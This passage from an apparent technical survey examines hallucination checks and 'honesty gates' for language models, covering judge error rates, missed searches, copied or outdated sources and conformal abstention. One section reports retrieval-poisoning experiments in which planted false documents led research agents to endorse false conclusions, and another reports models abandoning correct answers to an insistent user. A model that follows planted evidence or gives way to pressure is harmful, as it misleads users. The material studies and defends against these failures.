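*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives both rates for several current judges. It compares OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each. One test used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every passage that conflicted with the source or lacked support in it. The judges were instructed to flag unsupported information even if it might be true.

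Perplexity's decision model and gpt-6-sol had the same *balanced accuracy*, 82.7 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad responses a judge flags and the share of good ones it passes. But the two models made opposite errors, and that difference matters a great deal for a gate. In the table, selective risk is the share of released responses that contain something the source doesn't support. The last two columns follow from the error rates and the 35 percent of responses the annotators marked.

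| Judge | Bad responses missed | Good responses flagged | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 48% | 4% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 74% | 15% |

An operator could release the responses that both judges pass, block those that both flag and escalate the rest. Both judges were wrong on only 4 percent of the responses. The confidence figures are less helpful for finding mistakes. Across all the tests in the study, 69 percent of gpt-6-sol's errors had a confidence of at least 90 percent.

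Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled error-free and found errors in 128. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that wrong and ambiguous labels can change which judge ranks highest. RAGTruth may have fewer labelling errors, but gpt-6-sol's true false-alarm rate could still be lower than the measured 29 percent.

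Average accuracy also may not show how much a judge uses the evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 real-world claims from the web. It was right on 87 percent of them with evidence that human annotators had selected and 81 percent with no evidence, a difference of four claims. On 55 climate claims from social media, it judged only one more correctly with the evidence than without it. The model could evidently judge most of these claims from memory. Testing whether evidence corrects a judge's mistakes requires claims that the judge gets wrong without evidence, and these samples contain few of them.

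Judges also struggle when there is good evidence on both sides of a claim. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. On claims whose correct label was "conflicting", GPT gave 27 one-sided verdicts, 18 of them after listing evidence for the other side. Claude gave 33, 23 of them after listing such evidence. Instead of relying on the model's verdict, an operator could apply a fixed rule to its list, such as treating any claim with evidence on both sides as undecided, though this would probably send more answers to human reviewers.

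### Supported or true

A claim can be true without support from the source, like the one about Dickens's home in Kent. If the source is wrong, a claim it supports can be false. Belikova and Rykov call support from the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the facts "factuality". An evidence check measures faithfulness. Min and colleagues chose to measure support because sources disagree and users may trust different ones. They assume that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

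Even with an accurate source, the verdict depends on where the checker looks. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. The annotators marked this as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, but the page on *Românul* does. In 23 percent of a sample of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, the evidence against the claim was that Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. Such an omission is reasonable evidence against a claim about a film star's leading roles, but much weaker evidence against a claim about a minor donation to charity.

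*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes HaluGate, a checker built into a program that passes requests between users and language models in live services. HaluGate uses three small models in turn. The first identifies requests that call for facts, so that the system doesn't check a poem for errors. The second marks the words in the answer that the supplied context doesn't support. The third compares each marked phrase with the context and labels it contradicted, unsupported or, if the second model was wrong, supported.

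The context is whatever the answering model received from a tool, such as a database. In an example from vLLM, which developed HaluGate, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns "1887-1889" and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate marks both figures as contradictions. The operator can block the answer, which is the only option that keeps it from reaching the user, or can add a warning to its text, attach a warning that only software will see, or just log the result.

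vLLM calls the tool's reply "ground truth", but HaluGate tests only whether the answer matches it. If the database had listed 1950, the answer "1950" would pass, and a model that correctly answered 1889 from memory would get a warning. The test itself also misses many errors. On its own, the second model misses nearly half of the unsupported content, and about a third of its flags are false alarms. The third model can remove false alarms, but it sees only the phrases that the second has marked, so it can't recover what the second missed.

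HaluGate also can't check a factual answer if the model didn't call a tool. vLLM gives the example of a model that states from memory that Einstein was born in 1900. HaluGate can label this answer unverified, but it would give the same label to the correct year, 1879.

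## Errors that retrieval confirms or leaves standing

In many systems the model decides whether to search, so an evidence check can fail because the model never searches. It can also fail because the search returns pages that are false, irrelevant, outdated or planted, or because the model keeps its original answer even when the search returns the right page.

### Searches that never happen

Searching takes time and money, so many systems search only when the model seems unsure, for example when it gives its next words a low probability. A confident error therefore doesn't trigger a search. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example from DRAGIN, an earlier system of this kind. A model named the wrong film director, Mario Camerini, and DRAGIN measured little uncertainty at the name but much more at "II", which came from the question. Xue and colleagues' two-stage rule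 has the same weakness, because it also skips the check on answers the model is sure of.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, counted such failures in two search agents, models that work in steps and choose at each step whether to search. On four sets of questions that require combining facts, R1-Searcher made errors in 63 percent of the steps it took without searching, and Search-R1 in 34 percent. Some of these errors may come from bad reasoning, which a search wouldn't fix. The agents also searched when they could have answered from memory, in 20 percent of R1-Searcher's search steps and 28 percent of Search-R1's.

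Models have some sense of when to look things up. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. Yona and colleagues describe awareness of uncertainty as the control layer that governs when a search agent searches and how far it trusts the results. But when a model makes what they call an honest mistake, it has no uncertainty for that layer to act on.

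Commercial models differ in how often they search for facts too recent to be in their training data. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 percent of the news questions and 1 percent of the others. Each gave only two wrong answers to news questions without searching. Mistral Small searched on 20 percent of the news questions. On most of the rest it chose "not enough information", but it answered 20 of the 191 wrongly without a search. The study also covered Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it didn't record their searches reliably enough to interpret. Recent news is an easy case because the question often contains a date that the model can recognise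 as new, whereas nothing in a question about Masahito Noto's sport suggests that the model has learned the wrong one.

Training can reduce the problem a little. Wu and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers only if it had written its search queries with high certainty. Errors in steps without a search fell from 42 to 35 percent, and average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 31 to 34 percent.

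QuCo-RAG decides when to search by checking training text rather than the model's confidence. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in that text, and searches if the average is below 1,000. After each sentence, it checks whether the names that the sentence links ever occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. If they don't, it searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. On OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public, this beat the best alternative by 5 to 12 points. GPT-5-chat's training text is not public, so Min, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo-2's instead. GPT-5-chat's accuracy still rose from 50 percent without retrieval to 60 percent on one question set, and from 38 to 48 percent on HotpotQA.

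This method should catch invented links, but not falsehoods that the model learned from its training text. If three websites credit a film to the wrong composer, the two names occur together, so the count does not flag the error.

An honesty gate could run a search for every factual answer, however confident the model is. Searching after the model has answered would be safer, because retrieved pages can mislead it. In Min, Zhang and colleagues' tests, one search before answering raised the smallest OLMo-2 model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 22.6 to 29.7 percent, but cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a second question set from 29.5 to 12.9 percent.

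### Sources that repeat the falsehood

A page that copies an error is as relevant to the question as a page with the correct answer, so a search engine may return either. Suppose one website gets a founder's birth year wrong and four others copy it, while a town archive has the right year online. A checker that follows the majority will accept the wrong year, five pages to one, although there are only two independent sources.

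In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models handle such copies. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, product or place, and gave a source for each. Most of the models favoured government sources and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But when the table from a single social media user appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's. When the table appeared once with two users as its source, the models still favoured the government's, which shows that they were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found much the same with longer prompts, where repeated evidence gained influence faster than new evidence.

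Schuster and colleagues told the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition, which helped but usually didn't restore the models' original preferences. Training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the copy, and adding a prompt about credibility, worked better. In a comparison between a government source and an unnamed one, this cut the effect of repetition by 79 percent and kept 72.5 percent of the model's preference for the government source. These were forced choices without reasoning, so models that reason before answering may do better. An operator could also delete duplicates before the judge sees them, but copies on the web are often reworded.

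A false document can mislead a model, though, even when most of the retrieved documents don't support it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a model produce convincing documents supporting it. They added these documents to the search results of two open research agents, each running on three models. The table shows how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion, averaged over the six combinations.

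| False documents added | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

One false document misled the systems nearly as often as several did, and its position in the search results hardly mattered. A likely reason is that some of the false conclusions concerned methods or findings that don't exist, so genuine pages are unlikely to contradict them. The false document is then the only source on the point, and counting sources can't expose the error. But Google's closed system, Gemini Deep Research, adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one false document and 54 percent with three.

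*Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) describes a similar weakness in fact-checking. In its examples, GPT-4o still reached the right verdict when given five documents about the wrong person, but one misleading document about the claim itself led to a wrong verdict, even when other documents were included. Models often treated a confident tone as factual support, or relied on a matching name or number and missed the context.

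Having models debate the evidence helps only to a limited extent. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduced RAMDocs, a test that mixes ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents, and MADAM-RAG, a method in which several copies of a model debate what the documents support. MADAM-RAG improved on other methods but raised the score on RAMDocs to only 34.4 percent.

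NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audits how often popular chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the rate for ten chatbots at 35 percent in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining the ability to search the web. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28 percent for 11 chatbots tested in January 2026.

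A later test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), was more encouraging. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and otherwise gave muddled answers or failed outright. They also failed less often than search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The audits used different claims and chatbots, so the falling failure rates may not reflect a real improvement. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded, which suggests that weak sources contributed to the errors.

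### Questions that assume the answer

A question can already contain a falsehood. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. Someone who believes them may ask why Ukraine bombed the monastery, and a search for those words will tend to find pages that share the assumption. When NPR put that question to six chatbots, all of them rejected the premise, as did the AI summary at the top of Google's results. But journalists had covered the shelling widely, and there may be no page that corrects a false premise about an obscure person.

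An evidence checker can create the same problem if it builds its query from the answer it is checking. LLMpedia therefore leaves the claim out of its searches. QuCo-RAG searches for the subject and the relation, as in "Dickens last novel", and omits only the answer. Neither system's results show how much this choice helps.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested whether a model's false belief influences its search. They recorded wrong answers that two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, had given from memory, put each answer back into the conversation as a tentative guess, and let the model search about 100,000 documents. The share of final answers that repeated the guess rose from 2 percent to 10 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 3 percent to 21 percent for Nemotron.

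The guess didn't noticeably change which pages the models found. But Nemotron repeated the guess after 21 searches, none of which had found the page with the right answer. The guess may therefore cause errors by giving the model an answer to use when a search fails. The problem could be worse on the web, because a fixed collection of documents probably contains few pages that make the same mistake as the model.

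There is only weak evidence that searching for refutations remedies these errors. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) had agents search short documents about invented worlds, and found that opening counter-evidence more often didn't necessarily make their answers more accurate. The order in which evidence first appeared also affected the answers more when the agents had to search than when they received all of it at once. This is a reason for a gate to collect the evidence on both sides before giving it all to the judge at once.

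### When no source settles the matter

Many facts have no public record, or only an unreliable one. NPR's test included a question about how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. The evidence can't settle this, and ChatGPT answered well by saying that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Chatbots don't always handle such questions well. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

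Some checkers, such as FActScore, don't distinguish missing evidence from contradiction. If the answering model itself has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, the outcome depends heavily on the model. Pagadala and colleagues gave four open models passages that were on the topic but didn't contain the answer. They tested each model only on questions it had already got wrong from memory, so declining was usually the right response. Gemma 4 declined 58 percent of the time, Qwen3.5 42 percent, gpt-oss 32 percent and Nemotron less than 1 percent.

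An earlier answer in the conversation made some models less likely to decline to answer. Gemma declined 32 percentage points less often when its own wrong answer appeared earlier as a confident statement than when there was no earlier answer. It declined 383 questions when it saw only the passages, but gave its old wrong answer to 160 of them when that answer was restated.

A fixed rule is safer than leaving the decision to the model. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a commercial system, HALO, that declines, searches again or passes the request to a person when it finds nothing relevant. They illustrate it with invented figures for an imaginary insurer, so the paper doesn't show how well the rule works. A rule that blocks every answer without evidence will also block true answers about private, local or very recent matters.

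### Sources that have gone out of date

In one question, Pathirage and Srijomkwan asked when a company's stock had reached its highest price in the past year. The answer was right on the day the news article appeared but could be wrong a week later. The article stays online, and a checker that finds it will still count it as support for the old answer. A model that learned the answer while it was true will repeat it consistently, and so may other models with similar training data. Resampling, a cross-model check and an evidence check can therefore all pass the same outdated answer. *Worse than Zero-shot?* calls the mismatch in dates between claims and retrieved documents "a fundamental challenge" for fact-checking.

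Models search more often when a question contains a hint that the fact may have changed. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98 to 99 percent of the news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", but on only 77 to 82 percent of those that didn't. For Mistral Small, the figures were 34 and 2 percent. An operator could add the current date to every query, but the two groups contained different questions, so this comparison doesn't prove that adding a date would cause more searches.

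Old training data can also lead a model to reject something true. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer 79 news questions after an apparent search, and in 31 of those cases its stated reason included a "future" or "fictional" date. The search results may never have reached the model, so these cases illustrate the problem but are not a reliable measure of it.

QuCo-RAG can't solve this either, because training text from 2024 contains nothing about a match in 2025. A gate needs the date of the source as well as its content. It could then let a "supported" verdict expire, quickly for share prices and slowly or never for a composer's name. Preferring recent pages would help too, though a new page can repeat an old figure.

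### Right evidence that makes no difference

Finding the right page is usually the hardest part of answering a question by search. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions on which some agents found the key evidence and others didn't. Agents that found it answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for those that didn't. When agents found the evidence, they still failed about a quarter of the time.

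To study how models use evidence once they have it, Pagadala and colleagues turned search off and gave the models passages that contained the answer. They again asked each model only questions it had got wrong from memory. In one condition, the model saw just the question and the passages. In the others, it also saw its old answer, presented either as a confident earlier reply or as the claim of a user who was "certain" of it and asked for confirmation. The table gives the share of correct answers.

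| Model | Passages only | With its confident earlier reply | With an insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| gpt-oss | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| Nemotron | 73% | 57% | 40% |

In the first column, three of the four models corrected nearly all their errors when they were given the right passage, which is encouraging for evidence checks. But as in Lee and colleagues' test of judges, many of these errors may have been guesses, which are probably easier to correct.

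The other columns show that a model can become more likely to repeat an error simply because the error is in the conversation. When the user insisted, Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in 49 percent of cases. When gpt-oss abandoned a correct answer under the same pressure, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. A gate would treat these two failures very differently, because it can block a refusal or pass it on, but may release a confident repetition of the error.

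Based on the table, a gate should give the question and the passages to a judge in a new conversation, without the user's opinion or the earlier answer. For Nemotron, this alone improved results by 16 percentage points compared with leaving its own confident reply in the conversation. The judge has to see a claim to check it, but the gate can first ask for a fresh answer and then compare it with the claim.

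Pagadala and colleagues also tested ways to get the evidence to models that run their own searches. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of key documents found by 8.6 percentage points but accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Putting the key page at the top of the first results wasn't enough either, because the models opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36 to 46 percent of runs. Placing the passage itself in the prompt raised accuracy over an unaided search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, although the test had only about 25 questions. In 19 of 51 such runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though it had the passage from the start.

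### Planted evidence

Someone may also create the evidence on purpose. For example, models sometimes invent software packages, like the nonexistent Rust crates in Zheng and colleagues' study. One check is to look up the name in the public registry from which programmers download packages, and block the answer if the package isn't there. But if somebody has registered the invented name, the lookup succeeds, and a programmer who follows the model's advice installs that person's code.

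The lookup tests only whether the name exists, but the programmer needs to know whether the package is trustworthy. Defenders therefore check who published it, when, and who else uses it. A company can restrict its programmers to packages it has reviewed, specify exact versions, and hold back anything new or little used. Registries can reserve names that models often invent and remove malicious packages.

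A similar error occurred when NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. Meta AI did add that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Looking for the report on the magazine's website would have exposed the forgery.

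Ranking sources by reputation offers limited protection because a forger can make a document appear to come from a reputable source. Zhu and colleagues varied the apparent source of their false documents. The open agents adopted the false conclusion in 61 percent of reports when the document seemed to come from a prestigious institution and in 46 percent when it seemed to come from an obscure one. For Gemini Deep Research, the rate fell from 54 to 8 percent. Documents that looked like research papers misled the open agents 61 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those that looked like social media posts.

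They then tested two defences on one of the open agents, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60 to 76 percent of reports, depending on the model. Instructing the agent to treat retrieved claims as unverified until other sources confirmed them cut the rate to 37 to 57 percent. When a second agent instead checked the finished report claim by claim, the rate was 20 to 58 percent. With both defences it was 15 to 62 percent, and one model did slightly worse than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false document again and accept it.

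Yet when their only task was to classify the documents, five models with web search, including the three that powered the agents, had recognised every one as misleading. Zhu and colleagues discarded or rewrote any document that didn't get a unanimous verdict, so this isn't a detection rate. It does suggest that a gate should check doubtful sources separately, using a different search, before it uses them to judge an answer. The timing results also support checking sources first. False documents that arrived just before the agent wrote its report succeeded 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.5 percent for those present from the start, when later research could still displace them.

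### What a better retriever would fix

| What goes wrong | Would a better retriever fix it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't search | No, because nothing calls it | Searching for every factual answer, whatever the model's confidence |
| Sources repeat the falsehood | Partly, if a correct source exists and the retriever can find it | Tracing copies to their origin and counting them once |
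| The question assumes the falsehood | Partly, if some page corrects the premise | Leaving the claimed answer out of the query |
| No source settles the matter | No | A fixed rule to decline, hedge or escalate |
| The source is out of date | Mostly, if a newer source exists and has a reliable date | Verdicts that expire |
| The model ignores the right evidence | No | Putting the passage itself in the prompt and judging it in a new conversation |
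| Someone planted the evidence | Partly, because a good forgery looks like a good source | Confirming who published it, and checking it with a separate search |

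## What an honesty gate lets through

An operator who combines these checks into an honesty gate needs to know how many false answers will still reach users. Suppose a closed model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and that 130 of the errors are repeated and 70 are scattered. These figures are invented, but a 65 percent share of repeated errors is within the range that Darshan and colleagues measured in small models.

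The gate first samples several answers to each question and blocks those with low self-consistency. This stops 60 scattered errors, 10 repeated errors and 80 correct answers. Of the 850 answers it releases, 130 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 20 to 15.3 percent. Repeated errors make up 92 percent of the errors that pass.

The operator then adds a cross-model check and releases an answer only if a second model gives the same one. The second model gives the same wrong answer in 72 of the 120 remaining repeated errors. It gives a different answer in the other 48 and in the last 10 scattered errors. It matches 680 of the 720 right answers.

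| | No gate | Self-consistency | Self-consistency and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers released | 800 | 720 | 680 |
| Repeated errors released | 130 | 120 | 72 |
| Scattered errors released | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Coverage | 100% | 85% | 75% |
| Selective risk | 20% | 15.3% | 9.6% |

The two checks have halved the error rate but also removed 15 percent of the right answers. The first model repeats all 72 remaining errors, and the second model shares them. An evidence check could catch some of these errors, unless the sources repeat the same falsehood. Real gates can do worse than this one. Ding found that 48 percent of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to hard science questions were wrong.

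### Multiplying miss rates

The operator might have expected a much lower error rate. Suppose the second check had missed 10 percent of errors in a separate test, where most errors were scattered. At that rate, it would miss 13 of the 130 errors that pass the self-consistency check. With 680 right answers released, the predicted error rate would be 1.9 percent, a fifth of the actual 9.6 percent.

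The prediction fails because the checks aren't independent. The share of errors that pass both checks is the share that pass the first, multiplied by the share *of those* that pass the second. In the example this is 65 percent times 55 percent, or 36 percent. The 10 percent miss rate came from a mix of errors that rarely reaches the second check, because the first has already removed most of the scattered ones.

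Measuring the second check on all 200 errors would help, but not enough. Suppose it misses 60 percent of repeated errors, whether or not the first check blocks them, and catches every scattered one. It then misses 78 of the 200 errors, or 39 percent. Multiplying that by the first check's 65 percent miss rate predicts that 51 errors will get through both checks, but 72 do. The estimate is too optimistic because both checks are weak on repeated errors, even though they are independent within each type of error.

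Răduță and colleagues rely on this multiplication for HALO, their commercial system with six layers of protection. They state that the share of hallucinations that reach users is the product of the layers' miss rates. They specify that the layers must be independent, and they concede that a language model used as a judge can share the answering model's blind spots. But two of the layers keep records and monitor quality over time. These help find and fix problems later but don't block individual answers, so they have no miss rate to multiply.

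Răduță and colleagues tested only two of the checks, using the RAGTruth responses in which people had marked unsupported passages. A program that matches the response to the source text had an AUROC of 0.64, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge had 0.846. Averaging the two scores gave 0.841, slightly worse than the judge alone. Requiring a response to pass both checks could still work better than averaging, but they don't count the errors that passed both, which is the number needed to test their claim. When they used the matching program to withhold the half of the responses with the weakest support, 24.0 percent of the released responses still contained unsupported content, compared with 34.9 percent of all responses.

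Adding more judges has the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checks used in training. One found that nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If each judge misses 10 percent of errors, nine independent judges would all miss one error in a billion, but two would both miss one in a hundred.

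### What a lower error rate costs

An operator can always lower the number of false answers by blocking more, but this also blocks right answers. Yona and colleagues estimated this loss by simulating a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and has well-calibrated confidence. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the gate would release about 360 right ones and 19 wrong ones, and block 390 right ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, the loss would still be about 28 percent. It falls below 5 percent only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

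Even this may be too optimistic for a model with many repeated errors. If confidence is calibrated, the answers with the highest scores are almost always right, so a strict enough threshold can bring the error rate down to 5 percent. But suppose the 120 repeated errors and 720 right answers in the worked example all have perfect self-consistency. Even if the gate blocked every scattered error, 120 of the 840 released answers (14 percent) would be wrong. A stricter threshold couldn't lower that figure, because the remaining right and wrong answers would all have the same score.

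A better score can raise coverage and lower selective risk at the same time. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 labelled answers to predict whether an answer is right. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's P(True), the probability it gives to its answer being correct. On TriviaQA, with two confidence thresholds taken together, the trained copy raised coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered selective risk from 23.0 to 14.5 percent.

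The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a different set of questions, where it released 9.5 percent of answers and 43 percent of those were wrong. Under a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, it scored worse than refusing every question. An operator who trains a selector should therefore use labelled answers to the kinds of questions that users ask.

Yona and colleagues propose releasing doubtful answers with a hedge instead of blocking them. Suppose a model has 60 percent confidence in each answer in a group, and 60 percent of the answers are right. Blocking the group discards the right answers, while releasing it without a warning presents the wrong 40 percent as fact. With a suitable hedge, the user gets the information and knows to check it. This requires *faithful uncertainty*, meaning hedges that track the model's self-consistency.

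In the worked example, the self-consistency check blocks 150 answers, of which 80 are right and 70 are wrong. Releasing all 150 with "I'm not sure" would give users the 80 right answers and a fair warning about the whole group. But 130 of the other 850 answers would still be wrong and carry no hedge. Hedging therefore recovers useful answers without lowering the rate of confident errors. Yona and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that only giving models more knowledge can fix errors that a model makes with real confidence.

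Teaching a model to hedge is also difficult, because the training examples are fixed while the set of questions the model can answer changes during training. Training it to respond "I don't know" to a question it can answer teaches it to hedge unnecessarily. An operator can avoid this by adding the hedge outside the model, based on how well several sampled answers agree, but this requires several calls per question.

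### A gate built from three signals

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built and tested a gate that needs only text. It computes a *support deficit* from three signals between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is self-consistency over three samples. P measures how many words the answer shares with the answer to a reworded question. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied documents, or zero if no documents are supplied. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

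Under this formula, a repeated error can pass the gate. If a model answers "baseball" every time, however the question is worded and with no documents, A and P are 1 and C is 0. The support deficit is then 0.33, so the gate releases the answer.

Hintsanen tested the gate on 50 questions, alone and with an instruction telling the model to decline when the evidence was insufficient. Ten questions were answerable. For the other 40, the supplied text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, and some of these prompts also pressed the model for a confident answer. The table gives the share of all 50 questions on which the model hallucinated, usually by answering when it should have declined.

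| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

When two sources contradicted each other, the gate on its own let through 70 percent of the answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The models picked one source and stuck with it, so their answers were consistent, survived rewording and matched some of the supplied text. All three signals were therefore high, although the evidence didn't justify choosing either source.

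Hintsanen concludes that the instruction and the gate cover each other's weaknesses. The results support this only weakly, because adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for two models and prevented one hallucination in the third. The combination also declined one of the ten answerable questions for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Overall accuracy was 96 to 98 percent, but a system that declined every question would score 80 percent. The design also needs about 22 calls per question.

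The gate had a clearer advantage on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, asked without documents. The instruction alone made GPT-3.5 Turbo decline 62 of them, while the gate blocked all 100. However, the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. Without documents, an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. Because P counts shared words rather than shared meaning, the gate will tend to block long answers whose wording varies, whether or not they are true.

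In *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer describes another gate, which first tests the model on the subject. The user turns web search off and asks a simple question with an easily checked answer, such as the winning score in a league's final. If the model can't answer, the user doesn't rely on it for that subject. Otherwise the user turns search on, asks the real question several times and looks at how much the answers vary.

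The engineer asked four models 640 questions about eight sports leagues. Variation in the repeated answers predicted average accuracy well overall. The five results that fitted this pattern worst came from two leagues with little web coverage, and in four of them the answers were more consistent than accurate. The opening question can help screen out such subjects if the user checks that the answer is correct, not just that the model gives one. Gemini 3 Flash answered for every league, including those it kept getting wrong.

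### A guarantee that holds on average

All these gates need a threshold, and *conformal abstention* sets one with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, sample several answers to each question and count how many of the others match the chosen answer. The gate releases the answer if this count is at least λ. To choose λ, the operator needs *n* calibration questions with known answers and a limit α on errors. The operator takes the smallest λ for which

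n/(n + 1) · L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

L(λ) is the share of calibration questions on which the gate would release a wrong answer. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the gate also releases a wrong answer on the next question. In the worked example, the self-consistency check releases 130 errors on 1,000 questions. The left side of the formula is 131/1,001, or 13.1 percent, so the check meets a limit of 14 percent.

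The method guarantees that the chance of releasing a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets and new questions. This requires the calibration questions and the new question to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. Random draws from the same stream of questions meet this condition. In experiments with Gemini Pro, the method kept hallucinations within the chosen limits.

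Users could easily misread the limit. As Terven and colleagues note, it applies to the chance that any given question leads to a released error, not to the error rate among released answers. In the example, these are 13 and 15.3 percent, but the gap can be much larger. A gate that released only 100 of the 1,000 answers, all of them wrong, would still meet a limit of 11 percent.

The guarantee also says nothing about how the errors are distributed. The 13 percent in the example is an average over three groups:

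0.13 × 92% + 0.07 × 14% + 0.80 × 0% = 13%

The gate releases the answer on 92 percent of the questions where the model repeats the same error and on 14 percent of those where its errors vary. Although the gate fails on nearly all of the first group, the guarantee still holds because that group is small.

One response is to set different thresholds for different groups of questions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question, and reports better reliability within subgroups. This could help if repeated errors cluster in recognisable topics, such as minor athletes. But each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions about Alzheimer's patients, found that calibrating each group separately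 was inadequate when a group had few cases.

Repeated errors can't be such a group, because the operator would have to know that an answer is wrong before choosing its threshold. The operator can recognise high-agreement answers, but these mix right answers with repeated errors. Suppose again that the 120 repeated errors have perfect agreement, and the operator sets an error limit of 5 percent. Any threshold that releases the high-agreement answers lets through errors on 12 percent of questions, so the method can keep its guarantee only by blocking every answer.

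The guarantee can fail if conditions change after calibration. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) used a related method to build sets of options that should contain the right answer 90 percent of the time. The sets met that target when the models had not been influenced by others, but they contained the right answer only 73.9 percent of the time when each model faced peers that unanimously supported a wrong answer. The guarantee for a gate calibrated on models that answer alone may therefore not hold once the models can see each other's answers.

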